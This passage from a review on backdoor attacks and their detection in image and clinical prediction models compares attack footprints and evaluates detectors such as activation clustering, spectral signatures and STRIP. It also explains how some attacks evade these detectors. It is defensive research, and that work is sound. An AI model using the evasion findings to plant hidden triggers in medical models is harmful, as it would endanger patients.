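Of the ten attacks, BppAttack is the hardest to see in the image, but its traces in the trained model are about as conspicuous as those of a plain patch.

### Failed backdoors leave small footprints too

If a model never learns the trigger, it processes triggered images much like clean ones, so their features differ little. At a 5% poisoning rate, BppAttack succeeded on 98% of triggered images in one collection, and the features of triggered images differed from those of clean ones by 1.36 on one of the scales that Tajalli and colleagues used. At 0.3%, the difference was only 0.05, which would make the attack look very stealthy if reported alone, but the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of triggered images.

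The researchers therefore repeated their ranking without the 15 combinations with success rates below 60%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints in the input, features and parameters, so failed backdoors don't explain the main result.

They recommend that papers report footprints together with the attack success rate, accuracy on clean data, the poisoning rate and what the attacker controls. Researchers who claim that an attack is stealthy should say where its footprint is small, and a broad claim needs at least one measure from each of the three places. By this standard, the evidence for intensive-care records is incomplete, because neither the 2021 study by Joe and colleagues nor their 2022 study of missing values measured the model's features or parameters.

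Most of the measures are unsuitable for detecting an attack in practice, because they require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues intend them for researchers and for auditors with full access. Only one can be calculated from the model's parameters alone, and it is not very informative. It was 6.1 for a clean model, 6.6 for a model with a visible-patch backdoor and 3.6 for a model backdoored with Grond. Retraining a backdoored model typically changed it by about 17%, which is more than the difference between the clean model and the visible-patch model.

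### Attacks designed to blend in

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare poisoned records with clean records that have the same label, but the two groups won't necessarily differ in the trained model. For the backdoor to work, the model must treat a survivor whose record contains the trigger differently from other survivors, but it could, in principle, treat that survivor exactly like a patient who really died.

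In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to exploit this, but researchers have since found some. Khaddaj and colleagues note that methods based on separated features work against many attacks, but an attacker who expects these methods can design an attack that doesn't produce the separation.

Adap-Patch, an attack of this kind, was unreliable in the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues. Only two of its eight combinations succeeded on at least 60% of triggered images. But when they trained 15 models with one of those two combinations, 13 reached a success rate of at least 80%. By two measures, the features of all 15 were less separated than those of 28 models with other backdoors. A working backdoor can therefore sometimes leave little trace in the features, so a file isn't necessarily clean if these methods find nothing.

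### Tests on medical images

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on 4,708 chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a bright 3-by-3-pixel square, and the poisoning rates were 1%, 5% and 10%. Activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays on average at every rate, and it flagged no X-rays in five runs on clean data.

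Spectral signatures worked nearly perfectly within the poisoned class, although the area under the curve fell from 0.99 to 0.89 as the poisoning rate rose. Most of this fall comes from how Tamang calculated the score. Tamang ranked the images within each class and then pooled the ranks, so the highest-ranked images in the class without poison counted as errors. Even if every poisoned X-ray had ranked above every clean one in its class, the area would have been only 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90 at the three rates, which is almost exactly what Tamang measured.

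These results show that the methods can work on medical images, but not that they can find a faint trigger. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the trigger was a clearly visible square.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed on a dataset of ordinary photographs at a 10% poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. The dataset has ten equal classes, so poisoned images made up half of the target class. Tamang's version of activation clustering flagged nothing because it flags only groups that contain at most 35% of their class. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but a likely reason is that when half of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned groups are equally far from the class average and get similar scores.

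Clean data can also cause false alarms. In two of five runs on unpoisoned photographs, clustering flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images, and Tamang found no explanation.

Tamang also notes that few detection results have been published for medical images. For example, in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe an attack on raw CT scanner data as invisible. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, and the reconstructed images scored 0.98 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The paper reports no measurement of the model's features or parameters, where the work of Tajalli and colleagues suggests that a visually faint trigger may be conspicuous.

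### What changes with patient records

The rarity of an outcome strongly affects both methods, because they examine each label separately. Tamang gives the poisoned share of a label as:

poisoned share = poisoning rate ÷ (original share of the label + poisoning rate)

The table applies this formula and the guarantee of Tran and colleagues to the mortality benchmark, where 13.5% of training stays ended in death.

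| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target label | Gap that guarantees separation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14 |
| False alarms | 3% | 18% | 6 |
| Missed detections | 0.4% | 0.5% | 36 |
| Missed detections | 2% | 2.3% | 16 |

False-alarm attacks should be easier to find, because the poisoned survivors join a small group of recorded deaths. In a missed-detection attack, they would be relabelled deaths among more than 15,000 survivors. With a very rare outcome, however, the poison can take over the label. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a poisoning rate of 2% makes half of the recorded cases false, which is the situation in which both methods failed on photographs. (The recorded rate would also double, so a curator who counted the labels would probably notice.)

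Detection is even harder in small datasets. Tran and colleagues show that their guarantee requires roughly twice as many records when the poisoned share is halved.

Overlap between the outcomes may be a bigger problem than variety within them. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and still found almost all the poison, so their method may still work when one label covers deaths from many causes. But a network can tell a 6 from a 7 almost every time, while some patients look stable for 48 hours and then die. Their records look like those of survivors but carry the label "death", just as poisoned records do. A model trained without those records might well predict survival for these patients, so Chen and colleagues' most reliable test could flag the records as poison. Charting errors in the outcome would have the same effect.

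The dilution by unaltered channels that Nguyen and colleagues found in forecasting models also affects the spectral signatures method. When they applied it to traffic data with 30% of the channels poisoned, it scored 0.50 and 0.54 against two attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means no net benefit. Dilution should matter less for the 2021 trigger of Joe and colleagues, which alters all 17 variables.

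Logistic regression, one of the models that Joe and colleagues attacked in 2021, has no hidden layers to inspect. It adds up its weighted inputs to get the log-odds of death, a rescaled form of the risk. To raise a patient's risk from 5% to 50%, the trigger must add about 2.9 to this total. If that increase is spread evenly over 816 cells, each cell adds less than 0.004, so a developer who read through the weights would probably notice nothing.

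The developer could instead train a small neural network on the same file and inspect that network, since neither method has to be run on the model that the hospital will use. The 2021 trigger also worked on a multilayer perceptron, so a simple network should be able to learn it. Chen and colleagues released activation clustering in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the experiment would need little new software.

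## What can be detected when a single record reaches the model?

A hospital that buys a model without its training file can still inspect each record before the model uses it. Most checks that work on a training file don't work on a single record, because they count or average across many records.

| | Training time | Test time |
|---|---|---|
| Records to compare | Thousands | One |
| Patient's outcome | Recorded, perhaps falsely | Not yet known |
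| Time available | Weeks or months | Minutes |
| Share of altered records | 0.4% to 5% in the intensive-care experiments | Unknown, probably far lower |
| Other evidence | The source tables, if they still exist | The patient, earlier records, the device, a new measurement |

Gao, Kim and colleagues assume in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) that triggered inputs would be very rare compared with legitimate ones, but in experiments they are often common. To test false alarms, Joe and colleagues (2022) put the trigger mask into every survivor's test record. This is a sensible way to measure the attack success rate, but it doesn't show whether anyone could pick out one triggered record among thousands of ordinary ones.

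In the same attack, a curator could find about 61 identical masks in a training file with a poisoning rate of 0.4%, but a program that receives a single record has only one mask and no others to compare it with. If the program stored every incoming mask, it would still miss the attacker's first triggered record, but it could catch the second, because its mask would be an exact copy of the first one's.

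### Triggers that are stronger in use

Some attackers use a stronger trigger later than in training. Tajalli and colleagues measured both versions for three attacks on small colour photographs. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower when the change to the image is larger. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ average squared change)

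A drop of 10 points therefore means the average squared change is ten times as large. The last two columns give the results as a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

| Attack | PSNR in training | PSNR in use | Typical change in training | Typical change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 24.2 | 14.9 | 16 levels | 46 levels |
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 | 18.2 | 10 levels | 31 levels |
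| Adap-Blend | 26.4 | 20.9 | 12 levels | 23 levels |

A paper that shows only the training images from such an attack has not shown that its test inputs are hard to detect. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they measured the training images or the test inputs.

Three of the medical attacks appear to use the same trigger strength in training and in use. Joe and colleagues added the same trigger to training and test records in 2021, and in 2022 they used the same mask for both. Yang and colleagues give only one strength for their attack on CT scanner data. The plots and similarity scores for these attacks therefore describe the altered records at both stages, although an observer during training has very different information from an observer during use.

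Yang and colleagues also show that image quality is a poor guide to what a model can detect. When they tripled the trigger's strength from its lowest setting, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 98%, while PSNR, a measure of image quality, fell only from 43.7 to 43.6.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies reuse the training trigger, but a real attacker could later use one that never appeared in the training data. The model may therefore still respond to other triggers even after every record containing a known trigger has been removed.

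### How STRIP screens an input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe a screening method that later studies often use for comparison. It relies on the fact that a typical trigger works on any input. If someone blends a clean photograph with a different one, the model should become unsure or change its answer. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model should keep giving the attacker's answer. The method has five steps:

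1. Make copies of the incoming image, 100 in most of the tests.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, chosen at random from a set kept for this purpose.
3. Run the blends through the model and save the probability it assigns to each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

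With two possible outcomes, a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 and a prediction of 99% has an entropy of about 0.08. The user sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at the value that only 1% of them fall below, so the method needs no examples of the trigger.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five settings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in the other four settings.

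Making a trigger fainter helped the attacker very little. When the trigger was 90% transparent, almost imperceptible to people, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The method depends only on how firmly the model responds to the trigger, not on how visible the trigger is. In the second study, Gao, Kim and colleagues tried STRIP on a publicly available backdoored model whose trigger worked less reliably, on 97.4% of images. STRIP missed 7.3% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

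Medical triggers often cover the whole input, and STRIP can sometimes detect triggers that do. When Gao, Xu and colleagues covered entire photographs with a semi-transparent cartoon, STRIP separated all the triggered photographs from the clean ones. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) warns that STRIP fails when the trigger overlaps the main content of an image, because blending then changes the trigger too, but this result shows that the warning is too pessimistic as a general rule.

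They accept that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain kinds of input. The version of the missing-value attack that targets patients who weigh more than 80 kg uses such a trigger.

### Would blending work on patient records?

A mortality model has only two outcomes, and about 88% of the benchmark's test patients survived, so a randomly chosen partner for blending is usually a survivor. Blending two survivors' records should give a steady prediction of survival, even without a trigger. If STRIP treated every steady prediction as suspicious, it would flag many patients whose records have no trigger.

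Gao, Kim and colleagues found a remedy to this problem for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They blended each review only with reviews from the class opposite to the one predicted. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the share of triggered reviews that STRIP missed fell from 10.3% to 2.05%. A hospital could likewise blend each record for which the model predicts death with records of patients it predicts will survive.

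Blending records, as STRIP does, would not help with logistic regression. The model only adds up weighted cells, so averaging two records cell by cell averages the two patients' log-odds of death. If a triggered survivor has a predicted risk of 88% (log-odds of 2.0) and the other patient has a risk of 5% (log-odds of −2.9), the blend has a risk of about 38%. A dying patient whose predicted risk is also 88% gives the same result, so blending adds no information beyond the original prediction. A neural network can respond differently to the two blends, so STRIP might still work there.

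Blended patient records are also hard to interpret. Averaging preserves some relations, such as the total Glasgow coma scale score being the sum of its parts. But it turns verbal scores of 5 and 2 into 3.5, which isn't a possible score, and puts values of 0.5 in the missingness mask. The model never learned from such records, so its uncertainty about them may have little to do with triggers.

The alternative to averaging values is to swap them. For text, Gao, Kim and colleagues replaced 70% of the words in each copy, because words can't be added together. Their triggers had seven or ten words, of which only two or three would remain on average, but STRIP still detected most triggered texts. A similar test for hospital records could replace most of the cells with another patient's values. Every value would be realistic, but one patient's systolic pressure might appear beside another's diastolic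 pressure.

Adding two ECGs together may give a misleading result. If one heart beats 60 times a minute and the other 75 times, the blend shows about 135 spikes a minute at irregular intervals. A model that classifies heart rhythms might call almost every blend atrial fibrillation. Clean recordings would then produce constant predictions, which STRIP treats as a sign of a trigger. Aligning the heartbeats before blending might help, but it would also hide the irregular timing that the model is supposed to recognise.

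### Tests on speech and time series

A search of published studies found no error rates for test-time detectors on hospital records or medical images. Tamang's chest X-ray study, for example, ran its detectors only on training images. The nearest evidence comes from speech, which is also a signal over time.

Gao, Kim and colleagues tested STRIP on recordings of spoken digits, with background noise as the trigger. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for speech that alters each recording in two ways. The model's answer should change when the alteration destroys the content and stay the same when it preserves the meaning, so a recording that fails either test is suspicious. The detector uses only the model's answers and a set of clean recordings. Across seven attacks it did substantially better than four existing detectors, with an average area under the curve of 0.98.

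| Detector | Input | False alarms | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Film reviews, opposite-class blending | 3% | 2.05% |
| STRIP | Customer complaints | 3% | 3.5% |
| STRIP | Spoken digits | 3% | 5.3% |
| STEP | Speech, average over seven attacks | 4.5% | 4.5% |

(The complaints and spoken digits each had two model designs. The table shows the recurrent network for complaints and the network that reads the raw sound for digits.)

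The second kind of alteration in STEP may be easier to adapt to medicine than blending. A small change in the overall height of an ECG trace shouldn't turn a normal rhythm into an abnormal one, so a changed prediction would warrant a closer look. Researchers would have to check how often such changes alter a clean model's predictions.

On series with several variables, common detectors have done much worse. Nguyen and colleagues adapted STRIP and two other detectors to models that forecast traffic, weather and measurements from electricity equipment. One of the others, TeCo, checks how predictions respond when the input is corrupted, and the other, IBD-PSC, checks how they respond when the model's parameters are scaled up. These are the areas under the curve for two attacks:

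| Detector | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| STRIP | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Scores well below 0.5 mean that triggered inputs tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. In principle, a hospital could flag the inputs that look least suspicious instead, but it would need examples of the trigger to know that it should.

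These results don't show that STRIP would fail on intensive-care records, because Nguyen and colleagues had to change the method for forecasting models, which produce a series of numbers instead of predicting death or survival. But a record with 17 variables over 48 hours is more like their data than like a photograph, so STRIP's excellent results on photographs are no reason to expect equally good ones on intensive-care records.

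Nguyen and colleagues also consider the detectors too slow for real-time use. STRIP took 278 seconds to process 200 traffic samples, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone. An extra 1.4 seconds per patient would hardly matter for a mortality model that makes one prediction after 48 hours.

### One triggered record in 100,000

Suppose that one record in 100,000 carries a trigger, and that a detector misses 1% of triggered records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These error rates are close to STRIP's on photographs and far lower than any shown for hospital data. Among 100,000 records, the detector would almost certainly flag the triggered one, but it would also flag about 1,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

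For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean record in 100,000. None of these studies comes close to demonstrating a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean inputs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.15%, or 150 per 100,000 records. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 clean records with no false alarms, about 14 times the number in the whole mortality benchmark.

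STRIP's method for setting the threshold also fails at such low false-alarm rates. It assumes that the entropies of clean images follow a bell-shaped curve. With the averages and standard deviations that Gao, Xu and colleagues report, the threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 would be negative in all five settings. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never raise an alarm. A threshold based directly on the observed entropies might work better, because the entropies of clean and triggered images were far apart in some tests.

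A stricter threshold usually misses more triggers. For customer complaints, lowering the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.5% raised the share of missed triggers from 3.5% to 36.9%.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what staff have to do about each one. An intensive-care unit with 2,000 patients a year would take 50 years to see 100,000 records, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would get about 20 alarms a year. Staff could measure 20 patients' blood pressure again without much trouble, but investigating 20 suspected cyberattacks would be a serious burden.

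### The patient's history and a second measurement

Staff can respond to a doubtful record without proving that anyone tampered with it. If they take new readings and base their decision on those, they protect the patient whether the problem was a trigger, a loose sensor or a typing error.

A program can compare all 816 cells of the model's input with the patient's chart in a fraction of a second. This detects changes an attacker makes to the data on its way from the chart to the model, but not false values already in the chart.

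The patient's earlier records help most in checking values that seldom change. For example, if two measurements of the same adult's height usually differ by about 1 cm, a shift of 3 cm is three times the normal difference. For heart rate, the 2021 trigger's typical shift of three or four beats per minute would be indistinguishable from the patient's hourly variation.

Repeating a measurement can replace only the latest readings, because a nurse can't measure yesterday's blood pressure today. The trigger extends over 48 hours, so most of it would remain in the record. Replacing the latest readings might still weaken the attack on a recurrent network if, as Joe and colleagues suspect, the network relies mainly on the last hours of the record.

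The new measurement must also be independent of the attacker. Yang and colleagues consider attackers who insert the trigger inside the CT scanner or during data transmission. A repeat scan on the same machine could then contain the same trigger, produce the same false result and wrongly reassure the staff. A scan on another machine with a separate connection would be a better check, but it would expose the patient to more radiation. A radiologist could instead read the existing images without seeing the model's answer, since the attack is designed not to change them visibly.

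The bedside clinician is the most independent observer, but nearly all disagreements between clinician and model would have ordinary causes rather than a backdoor. A clinician is also more likely to question a prediction of death for a patient who looks well than a prediction of survival for a patient whose decline isn't yet visible.

The intensive-care studies by Joe and colleagues and the CT study by Yang and colleagues did not test whether comparing a record with the patient's history, or repeating the measurement, would catch triggered records. Neither did the studies of STRIP, STEP and the forecasting models, so it is unknown how many these safeguards would catch.

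Researchers could use existing data to test whether comparing a record with the patient's earlier ones helps detect poisoning. According to Joe and colleagues, MIMIC-III contains 61,293 hospitalisation records from 38,597 patients, so about 37% of the records follow an earlier record from the same patient. Researchers could add a trigger to some of these later records and compare how often they are flagged by a program given the patient's earlier records and by one without them. The other 63% of records have no earlier stay in the database to compare with.
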